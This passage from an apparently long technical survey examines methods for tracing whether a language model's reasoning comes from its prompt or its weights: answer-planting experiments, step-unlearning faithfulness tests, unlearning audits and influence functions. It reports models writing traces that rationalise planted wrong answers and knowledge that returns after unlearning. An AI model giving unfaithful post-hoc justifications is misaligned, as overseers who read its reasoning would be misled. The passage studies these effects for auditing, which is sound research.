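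The study also found that the model reaches the same answer in several ways. When the model is about to write that Max is a tumpus, the word "tumpus" already appears in the question and in the step it has just written. Different heads collected the word from each place, and some also collected it from the worked examples, where it had a different role. Inference steps drew on the model's own earlier text, while copying steps drew on the question. Circuit tracing can show that a step depends on an earlier one, which a reader can't establish from the written reasoning alone. But if the earlier step contains a recalled rule, the tracing has to go back to where the model first produced that rule.

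Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study reasoning in a freer format or the role of MLPs, which probably store much of what a model knows. Their results describe how one small model handled one kind of problem, so the change at layer 16 shouldn't be taken as a general boundary between recalled and supplied skills.

### From names to procedures

It is easier to know where to apply a probe for a name than for a procedure, because a name occupies a few tokens while a procedure can affect every token in a step. Suppose a model applies the digit test to 7,854 and writes "4 − 5 + 8 − 7 = 0". The four digits are in the question, so a probe for copying could correctly classify them all as coming from the prompt, even if the model recalled the test from pretraining. The evidence of the procedure is in the order of the digits and the alternating signs. If the prompt describes the test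 in words, looking for copied text would miss the description's influence, because the model doesn't copy those words into the calculation.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer acknowledge that their probe works poorly when an answer has no clear name to locate, and suggest combining evidence from a whole sequence. Islam and colleagues' method does cover whole explanations, but they derive its two directions from instructions about which answer to give, so those directions may not detect whether a model is following a supplied procedure. They also found that the activity associated with step-by-step prompting lies close to the prompt direction. This may be because a model reasoning in steps keeps reading its own earlier text, which would make even a recalled procedure look more like a supplied one as the trace gets longer.

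Translation gives some direct evidence that results for facts don't carry over to skills. Kahardipraja and colleagues found task heads using factual questions, but those heads didn't work for translation. They repeated the search with translation prompts and found 15 heads whose activity could make a model translate without being asked, across several pairs of languages. As with function vectors, this activity probably selects an ability that is already in the weights. The result shows that researchers can locate a signal for a skill, but not that they can tell whether the method came from a description in the prompt or from the model's own recall.

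Code generation also tests more than names. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studies cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned about programming. The researchers steered the model towards one source by altering its internal activity, with up to 12.6% more success than a random baseline. The effect depended on the size of the model, the type of task and the direction of steering. This control is modest, and it again relies on conflict between the sources. Choosing between an old and a new way to write a piece of code may also be more like choosing between two facts than carrying out a long procedure.

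A dataset like AttriWiki, but for skills, would need procedures that the model can get from only one source. A researcher could invent a set of procedures, fine-tune one copy of a model on half of them, and describe the other half in the prompt, then swap the halves for a second copy. Each procedure would then appear under both labels, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the procedure. The tests should also include prompts that describe a procedure irrelevant to the problem, to distinguish using a procedure from just having it in the prompt.

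When a skill is available from both the prompt and the weights, researchers need a label that doesn't come from the probe. One option is to use two versions of a procedure that differ harmlessly. For example, the digit test works from either end of a number. For 7,854, starting from the right gives "4 − 5 + 8 − 7" and starting from the left gives "7 − 8 + 5 − 4", and both equal zero. If a model has learned only the first version and the prompt describes the second, the order of the digits shows which version the model followed, and the prompt doesn't contradict anything the model knows. A researcher could then compare the probe's label with the written step. Some cases would remain unclear, because a model might take the order from the prompt and recall the rest of the test from its weights.

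## Changing the weights: planted answers and erased steps

Removal tests change only the prompt, and probes only measure the model's activations, so neither changes the weights. To test whether a skill comes from the weights, researchers have to change them, either by training the model on something false or by using training to erase something true.

The prompt can include or omit a page that explains the digit test, and the model can know the test or have lost it, so changing both sources gives four possible runs. If the model fails only when it has neither source, then either one is enough without the other. Researchers couldn't establish this for that model by editing the prompt alone. The result still wouldn't show which source the model used in the ordinary run, where it had both. This conclusion also depends on researchers being able to remove one skill and leave everything else intact,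 which is difficult.

### Planting a wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, asked whether reasoning models get their answers from their traces or from memory. They tested eleven open-weight models, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly. They interfered in three ways:

1. They took the model's own trace, added a misleading cue such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and let the model continue.
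2. They fine-tuned the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question. The model then wrote a new trace and answered.
3. They did both, giving the fine-tuned model its original trace with a cue added. The cue and the planted answer pointed to the same wrong answer in one version and to different wrong answers in another.

Two success rates measure the effects:

cue success rate = answers that match the cue ÷ questions tested

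planting success rate = answers that match the planted answer ÷ questions tested

The next table gives the results for 400 questions with short written answers, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to their multiple-choice results.

| Model | Cue alone | Planted answer alone | Both, same target | Different targets: cue's answer | Different targets: planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
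| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memory retrieval operate at the same time. The table shows that either one can change an answer, but it is weaker evidence that both contribute to the same answer. If the cue and the planted answer worked independently, the success rate for R1-Llama-8B with a shared target would be 1 − (1 − 0.563) × (1 − 0.320), or 70%. For the other three models it would be 75%, 41% and 30%. The observed rates are close to these, so the cue may have changed some answers and planting the answer may have changed others.

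The results with different targets also don't look like a simple contest between the planted answer and the cue. R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer to 29.2% of questions when there was no cue and to 55.2% when a cue pointed to a different answer. One possible reason is that the model wrote a new trace only in the run without a cue, and working through the problem again may have made it less likely to give the planted answer.

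### Subject, size and training

Both success rates were lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and in larger models than in smaller ones. They were higher in distilled models, which learn to imitate traces written by a stronger model, than in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Wang and colleagues interpret low rates as a sign that reasoning dominates.

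A low rate can also mean that the answer is firmly stored in the model's weights. A large model may then give that answer despite an unsupported cue or a recently planted falsehood, whether or not it needed its reasoning trace. The distilled models also come from different families than the others, so training method isn't the only difference between the groups.

Some of the fine-tuned models argued for the planted answer. One question asks which right of employees is protected by rules on occupational health and safety. R1-Llama-8B originally chose "healthy and safe working conditions". After the researchers planted "work-life balance", its new trace went through all four options and found that work-life balance fitted best. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, and measure it as:

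post-hoc explanation rate = planted answers that the trace also supports ÷ questions tested

The rate was higher in distilled models and lower in larger ones. But it is calculated over all the questions, so it tends to rise with the planting success rate. Suppose one model gives the planted answer to 40 of 100 questions and argues for it in 30 of those, while another gives it to 10 and argues for it in 9. Their rates are 30% and 9%, although the second model argues for 90% of its planted answers and the first for only 75%.

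The name also implies that the answer came first, but the rate measures only how often the trace and the answer agree. Fine-tuning might instead have changed the steps, which then led to the answer. To test which came first, Wang and colleagues interrupted traces after each step and measured the probability of each answer. When the model ended on the planted answer, that answer had been the most probable throughout the trace. When it ended on a different one, the planted answer's probability started high and fell as the trace went on. These results support their account of the traces that ended on the planted answer, and they also show that a written trace can override a memorized answer.

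### How a planted answer differs from a learned one

Fine-tuning did plant the answers. When the researchers asked for an answer with no trace, the models gave the planted one 87.5% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject. To check whether fine-tuning had damaged performance elsewhere, the researchers planted wrong answers in mathematics and logic and then tested other subjects. Accuracy with a trace barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.6%.

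Accuracy without a trace went from 26.1% to 26.3%, but guessing among four options would give about 25%, so there was almost no accuracy above chance to lose. A larger problem is that if a model can hardly answer such questions without a trace, the planting may have created a memory where the model had none it could use. The planting success rate would then measure how well a newly trained answer competes with reasoning, not how often the unmodified model retrieves answers.

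Like the fine-tuning in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, this training is only a proxy for pretraining, because the model saw each question eight times in the same wording. Wang and colleagues report that the model still gave the planted answers when the questions were rephrased. But the published rates for rephrased questions are identical to those for the original questions in all eleven subject groups, and some, such as 97.5%, are impossible with the stated sample of 50 questions. The table is probably a copying error, so the claim is unsupported.

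The researchers also looked for the attention heads involved by training a probe on each head's activity to predict whether an intervention had succeeded. In R1-Llama-8B, on mathematics and logic, the most predictive heads were in layers 12 to 16. In R1-Qwen-7B they were in layers 15 to 20. Copying the activity of R1-Llama-8B's top 5% of heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for random heads. Copying in the other direction produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

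These heads clearly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues describe them as controlling the choice between reasoning and retrieval, but the copied activity might carry the answer itself. Copying activity from a different question with a different planted answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Training a model to forget its shortcuts

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a model that recalls an answer and invents a justification gets the same reward as one that works the answer out. Wang and colleagues' remedy, FARL, alternates reinforcement learning with steps that make the memorised answers less likely. The table shows the effect of training on mathematics and logic when the cue and the planted answer point to different targets.

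| Model and training | Follows the cue | Gives the planted answer | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, original | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
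| FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement, and FARL adds 1.2 points in other subjects for both models. For R1-Qwen-7B, the share of planted answers more than tripled, from 5.9% to 20.1%, even though FARL is meant to suppress retrieval. The cue had dominated the original model, so weakening it may have left more room for the planted answer. The two rates together fell from 82.1% to 49.6%. Wang and colleagues report this as a 60.4% cut in the model's overall rate, but 60.4% is the share that remained.

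### Reasoning and retrieval are not prompt and weights

In this study, "retrieval" means recalling an answer, and "reasoning" means reaching it through a trace. A trace can use skills supplied in the prompt or recalled from pretraining, for example to determine whether 11 divides 7,854.

| | From the prompt | From the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Follows a digit test that the prompt describes | Recalls the digit test and applies it |
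| Retrieval | Copies "yes" from a list of answers | Remembers that 7,854 is a multiple of 11 |

Wang and colleagues compared recalled answers with traces, and none of their prompts supplied a procedure. When a model resists a planted answer in mathematics, it may be relying heavily on its weights, which hold the procedures it uses to check the answer. The cue gives only an expert's supposed opinion, with no argument, so it doesn't test reasoning in the ordinary sense. An auditor can use the study to examine whether a trace affects an answer, but not where the skills in the trace came from.

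### Erasing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, took the opposite approach and tried to remove knowledge stated in a trace. In their Parametric Faithfulness Framework, they changed the weights to erase the content of a reasoning step, then checked whether the model's answer changed.

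The framework is meant to address a weakness in earlier tests, which delete or corrupt a step in the written trace. Deleting a step leaves the knowledge in the weights, so the model may reconstruct the step and give the same answer. If researchers insert a mistake, the model may follow the false text even though its weights contain the correct knowledge. Tutek and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether the answer depends on the written trace. Researchers have to change the weights to find out whether the trace reflects knowledge that the model uses internally.

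Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, then answers it again after writing a trace. The researchers keep only questions where the two answers agree.
2. They divide the trace into sentences and take one sentence at a time.
3. They train a copy of the model to make that sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable, given the text before them. At the same time, they train it to keep its predictions for four sentences from other questions. They change only one matrix in each layer's MLP, where earlier research located much of a model's factual memory.
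4. The altered copy answers the question directly, with no trace. If its answer differs from the original, the step counts as faithful. A trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does.

This kind of training is called machine unlearning. Three controls check whether it worked. Efficacy measures how much less probable the sentence became:

efficacy = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

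Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer doesn't change. The third control is accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The first version of *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* gives results for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%, and specificity from 95% to 99.5%. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. Erasing a step changed the answer on 22% to 71% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasing a step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in the trace did.

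Erasure often changes the written reasoning as well as the chosen answer. In one example, Llama 3-8B was asked what happens to a pond after a week of heavy rain, with "melted", "dehydrated", "bloated" and "salted" as the options. It chose "bloated" and generated the explanation that the water had made the pond swell. After one round of erasure, all the probability had moved to other options, and the model's new trace included the claim that a pond can't bloat because it isn't a living being. When erasure changed a model's answer both with and without a trace, 67% to 94% of the new traces supported a different answer, as judged by a language model.

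An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Tutek and colleagues list three possible explanations: the erasure failed, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the trace didn't reflect how the model reached it. So they treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on how often traces are faithful, provided the changes come from losing the erased content.

### Erasing an irrelevant sentence also changes answers

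That condition often fails. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the experiment with two controls. In one, they erased a sentence of similar length from an unrelated trace. In the other, they shuffled the words of the real step before erasing it, keeping its vocabulary but destroying its meaning. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama 3-8B changed its answer.

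| Dataset | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1% | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Sports | 26.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| StrategyQA | 34.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Average | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |

When asked which object refracts light, the model stopped choosing eyeglasses after the researchers erased a sentence about how long certain things take to decompose. On average, erasing unrelated sentences changed about three-fifths as many answers as erasing real reasoning steps. Erasing real steps therefore has an additional effect, but a single changed answer doesn't show whether the model lost the relevant knowledge or the erasure merely disrupted it.

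The original controls could miss this because they average over single erasures, while the main measure counts a trace as faithful if any one of its erasures changes the answer. Suppose an erasure changes the answer to an unrelated question 3% of the time, which is a specificity of 97%. If these accidental changes are independent, the chance of at least one in a trace with eight steps is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. That is close to the rate Mitsuhashi and colleagues found for irrelevant steps.

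As further support for the method, Tutek and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and the share of changed answers, which they took as a sign that traces are generally faithful. But general damage to the model would produce the same correlation. On StrategyQA, the strongest erasure they tried on Llama 3-8B changed 97% of the answers under study, but specificity fell to about 60%.

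The gap between real and control erasures was much smaller in Llama 3-70B than in the 8B model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. If so, answers would be overdetermined within the weights, and single erasures would be less informative for the large models that auditors most need to examine.

### Answers that depend on both sources

Zaman and Srivastava applied step erasure to answers that a hint in the prompt had changed. They selected traces that never mentioned the hint, which would be classed as unfaithful by a standard test. For Llama 3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test counted as faithful under erasure, on every task and with every type of hint. An answer can therefore depend on both the prompt, since the hint changed it, and the weights, since erasing a step changed it again. This figure again needs caution,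 because Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that side effects of unlearning explain much of the high rate in this model.

Researchers can also train models to score better on these measures. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues had three models write several traces per question, then trained them to prefer the traces that scored highest. In 47 of 55 comparisons, training on the erasure measure improved scores on tests that alter the text. Training on those tests improved the erasure measure in 40 of 48 comparisons. The two kinds of test seem to reward some of the same properties. But the gains on the erasure measure were small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model would also score higher if unlearning disturbed it more easily.

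Sun and colleagues point out that step erasure covers only knowledge that the trace states. This seriously limits its use for skills. If a researcher erases the step "4 − 5 + 8 − 7 = 0", the training makes those numbers less probable after the same question, but the model may still apply the digit test to 9,163. To erase the test itself, the researcher would have to train on many numbers and many ways of writing the calculation, which could damage ordinary subtraction. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in plain language partly because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic.

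The framework also measures the answer the model gives without a trace. It assumes that when this answer matches the one given after a trace, the model reached both in the same way. For a long calculation, the model may need to write out the steps, so there may be no direct answer to compare.

### Checking whether knowledge is gone

Developers also use unlearning to remove, for example, private data or hazardous knowledge. They usually check the model's outputs, but a model can stop stating something that it still represents internally. Goel and colleagues looked for such leftover knowledge in three models. They used TOFU, a dataset of invented author profiles, and trained probes to detect which profiles the model should have forgotten.

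The next table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Forget quality compares a model's outputs with those of a model that never trained on the profiles, and 1 is a perfect match. NPO is the method that Tutek and colleagues used.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Information removed (bits) | Information remaining (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
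| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the profiles | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

Every approximate method left much more information than retraining did. The outputs could also mislead about how much remained. In Google's Gemma, NPO and SimNPO had the same forget quality, 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits and SimNPO left 0.13. RMU left the least information, 0.07 bits, but its forget quality was only 0.56.

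The exact amounts are less reliable than the overall pattern. By definition, the information removed and the information remaining add up to what the original model's activity revealed, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, however, it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The estimate of remaining information is also a lower bound, so although a high value is a warning that knowledge remains, a low value doesn't prove that it's gone.

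Even when these probes succeed, the model may no longer be able to answer questions about a profile. But the models that retained more information tended to be those whose forgotten knowledge could be restored, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 depending on the model and the method of recovery. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the models had learned the profiles in fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for knowledge from pretraining.

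### Knowledge that comes back

Knowledge can return after unlearning because the weights still held it or because someone supplied it again. These cases look alike from outside. *UnUnlearning* (2024) introduced the term "ununlearning" for the second case, in which a prompt teaches a model something it had lost or never learned. This can happen even if developers retrain the model from scratch without the relevant data, so removing a skill from the weights limits only what the model can do unaided.

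Other experiments suggest that supposedly forgotten knowledge stayed in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some of it by changing only the emphasis of the prompt, and recovered about twice as much this way as by randomly sampling the model's answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text could restore forgotten answers when the text had the same sentence patterns but was about different people or things. The new text didn't contain the answers, so the weights must have retained something of them.

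Retraining a model on the lost material itself is weaker evidence, because the model may learn it again. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used unlearning to make a model behave like a beginner whom others could teach. Relearning improved the model's accuracy but didn't restore it to the original level, and the gap was wider when the researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the material.

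Recovery doesn't always work. In one test from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's score from 78.9 to 0, and five examples from the forgotten material raised it only to 0.01. Rewording the questions didn't help either. Other prompts might still work, since the test only shows that these were not enough.

Unlearning can also damage a model's use of the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading methods often stop a model from using the removed information even when the prompt states the correct answer. This undermines the four-run design at the start of this section. If a model fails with the digit test erased and the explanatory page in its prompt, it may have needed its own knowledge to follow the page, or the erasure may have trained it to avoid the subject. The paper proposes versions of several unlearning methods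 that remove knowledge about as well as the originals but still let the model use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. Researchers comparing prompted and pretrained skills would need similar methods.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

A developer who says that a model can't do something should say under what conditions, since different tests support different claims.

| Result after unlearning | What it supports |
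|---|---|
| The model fails an ordinary test | It doesn't show the ability with that prompt |
| It succeeds when the prompt only names the skill or rewords the question | The weights still hold the skill |
| It succeeds after fine-tuning on text that doesn't teach the skill | The weights still held much of what it needs |
| It succeeds when the prompt describes the skill | It can follow the description, whether or not the weights hold the skill |
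| It fails even with a description | The skill may be too hard for it, or unlearning may have damaged its use of the prompt |

The conditions that matter depend on what access a user has. A user of a hosted model can supply a description but usually can't change the weights directly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a claim about that model should also cover what it can do after fine-tuning.

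The most informative comparison is with a model that never learned the skill, like the retrained model in Goel and colleagues' audit. They could build that model because they knew exactly which profiles to leave out. To do the same for a skill such as the digit test, a developer would have to find every pretraining document that explains or demonstrates it, including worked sums that never mention the rule.

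## Tracing reasoning steps to pretraining text

To show that a model learned a skill in pretraining, researchers need the training text and evidence that links the text to a reasoning step. This evidence can be a matching phrase, a statistical association, an estimate of how a document changed the model, or a comparison with a model trained on different text. The comparison is the strongest evidence and usually the most expensive.

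Much of this research uses OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data as well as their weights.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for phrases from the model's response in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest exact matches, keeps those that are long and contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one.

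In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem by calculating the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210. The tool found the same working in data from post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the match doesn't show that the model learned the calculation in pretraining. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document may have had no effect on the output.

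The number of documents from each training stage affects these searches too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2-32B's English answers to moral questions and reports that 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining. But pretraining supplies about 97% of the documents in the collection, so a random sample would give a similar figure. Post-training accounted for 2.8% of the matches, about 50 times its share of the documents.

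A search for exact wording can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports that a model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although its training data never contained them in that form. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a model derived something rather than recalled it.

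### How STIM scores a token

STIM, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, counts associations between words instead of looking for a source document. It scores each token in a reasoning step by comparing the model's preferences with word frequencies in the pretraining text:

1. It takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most probable at that point, with their probabilities.
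2. For the local score, it finds the longest run of words just before the chosen token that also precedes that token somewhere in the corpus. It then counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows those words.
3. For the mid-range score, it finds the shortest part of the model's earlier answer that leads the model to produce the token without seeing the question. It picks the five most influential tokens in that part and counts how often each candidate occurs near them in the corpus.
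4. For the long-range score, it does the same with the five most influential tokens in the prompt.
5. It calculates the rank correlation between the probabilities and each set of counts. The highest of the three correlations identifies the dominant source.

In one published example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The table shows how the scoring would work with only four candidates and invented counts.

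| Candidate | Model's probability | Local count: follows "appearing" | Mid-range count: near earlier words in the answer | Long-range count: near words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 900 | 300 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 400 | 500 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 700 | 600 | 50 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

For n candidates without ties, the score is:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

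The local counts put the candidates in the same order as the model does, except that 6 and 4 are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the real example, the local, mid-range and long-range scores were 0.81, 0.24 and 0.03, so Li and colleagues attribute the error mainly to local memorization.

All three scores concern associations in the pretraining text. They differ in which part of the current text seems to trigger the association, so a high long-range score doesn't mean the prompt supplied the skill.

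### What the 67% figure means

Li and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on four tasks and repeated part of the analysis on the 7-billion version. Each task had an ordinary form and an unusual one, with changes such as larger numbers, binary arithmetic or rarer fruit. A separate model picked out the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o identified the wrong tokens in that step.

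| Task | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unusual | Wrong tokens with local score highest: ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 82.0% | 25.6% | 67.3% | 47.4% |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 51.7% | 44.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Capitalizing titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |

The local memorization score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This doesn't show that local associations caused that share of the errors, because one score has to be the highest even when all three are low. The table also leaves out correct tokens, for which the local score might be highest just as often.

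The scores do help somewhat in locating errors. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was one of the wrong ones about 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for a token chosen at random. But memorization wasn't always harmful. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, while incorrect steps had higher scores on unusual problems. Li and colleagues suggest that familiar patterns help when they fit the problem and mislead the model when they don't.

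A correlation between a model's answers and corpus frequencies is weak evidence that the model recalled those answers from pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict common continuations, so its preferences will often follow corpus frequencies even when it is calculating, and a number that is common in the corpus may also be the correct answer.

The local score is also poorly suited to detecting recitation. If a model copies a long, rare passage, the preceding words may occur in the corpus with only one continuation. The model's first choice then has a count of 1 and the other 19 candidates have a count of 0. This gives a score of only 0.38, while a common two-word phrase can score much higher.

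Li and colleagues counted words in Dolma 1.7, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as strictly only a proxy for the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on. Many common phrases probably have similar frequencies in both, but the count for a rare phrase could be wrong.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence functions estimate the contributive attribution of a training document. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the effect on an output's probability from the finished model:

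influence of document d on output y = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

The list g(d) shows how much a small change in each weight changes the model's loss on the document, and g(y) shows the same for the output. If the same weight changes make both the document and the output more probable, the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change, and its inverse reduces the contribution of changes that would disrupt the rest of what the model learned.

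For a toy model with two weights, suppose g(y) is (2, 1), g(d) is (3, 4), and the curvatures are 1 and 4. The influence is 2 × 3/1 + 1 × 4/4 = 7. For a document with g(d) = (−3, 4), the influence is −6 + 1 = −5, so training on that document made the output less probable. A real model has billions of weights, which makes H far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use approximations, such as treating the layers as independent.

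### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study of how pretraining documents affect reasoning. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, including its written steps.

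| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example | How tall is the tallest mountain? | What is (7 − 4) × 7? |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7B model | 55% of questions | 7.4% |
| Same, 35B model | 30% | 0% |
| Influence of one document across questions | Mostly unrelated | Similar within most tasks |
| Influence of individual documents | Usually larger and more variable | Usually smaller and steadier |
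| Prominent sources | Wikipedia and trivia | Mathematics, code and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites |

Many documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also influenced its answers to others with different numbers. Some contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and others had code that calculates the slope. Documents that set out this procedure were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

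Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers. They also checked whether the answers were missing from their sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the result of an intermediate step but weren't among the 500 most influential.

This is reasonable evidence against simple copying, at least for these tasks. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same correlations, although some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

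The sample is a larger concern because its 2.5 billion tokens were a small part of the pretraining data and could have missed rare documents with a large influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also generated the answers with fine-tuned models but scored only pretraining documents, so their rankings can't reveal a procedure that the models learned in fine-tuning. They checked the method by removing influential documents and retraining, but they used fine-tuning data, which is only a stand-in for pretraining.

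The study's account of what models can do is now mainly of historical interest, but its distinction between facts and procedures still matters. Researchers with open training data have since tested the study's methods more directly.

### Testing influence by retraining

There was already reason to doubt the estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing training examples or changing their weight.

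Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where the source in the training data was known. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test items that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences missing from the other model's data.

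On average, the methods gave those sentences higher scores than other text, but the results varied widely. In the largest models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target construction when it was a phrase like "there are few cars". The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. With one method, about two-thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. An auditor therefore can't assume that the highest-ranked document taught the model a particular fact.

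Facts were also hard to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for 20.5% of the facts that its training text supported. When the researchers removed the sentences they could find that linked the two names in a fact, along with many sentences that mentioned only one, the figure fell by just 3.2 percentage points. The model could evidently produce many of the answers from other text or from general patterns. This resembles overdetermination, except that the overlapping sources are different training documents rather than the prompt and the weights.

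A group of documents can affect what a model learns even when none of them contains an obvious example of it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five small models. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that their filters identified as direct examples and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without similar sentences chosen at random.

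The influential sentences more often shared parts of their grammatical structure with the test sentences. Shared vocabulary didn't explain the effect. The influential sentences were only slightly closer in wording to the test sentences than random ones were, and removing sentences chosen for similar wording did less damage than removing the influential ones. If reasoning skills work the same way, a model could learn much of the digit test from sums and discussions of remainders that never mention the number 11. But the experiment tested grammar, so this is only an inference.

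Bordt and Pawelczyk provide more direct evidence about reasoning. They replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model's pretraining data with artificial school-level mathematics problems, then compared it with the original OLMo model. The new model did much better on problems of this kind, including some that needed more steps than any it had seen in training. They ran nine other experiments in the same training run, but they tested for interactions between the experiments and found little.

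This comparison shows that text added in pretraining can teach a reasoning skill. It doesn't show which problem taught which step, and the skill may depend on arithmetic from elsewhere in the corpus. For an ordinary ability, adding up influence by document type may be more reliable than naming a single source. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that applies this approach to social reasoning, such as interpreting other people's beliefs and intentions.

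### Finding the stage of training

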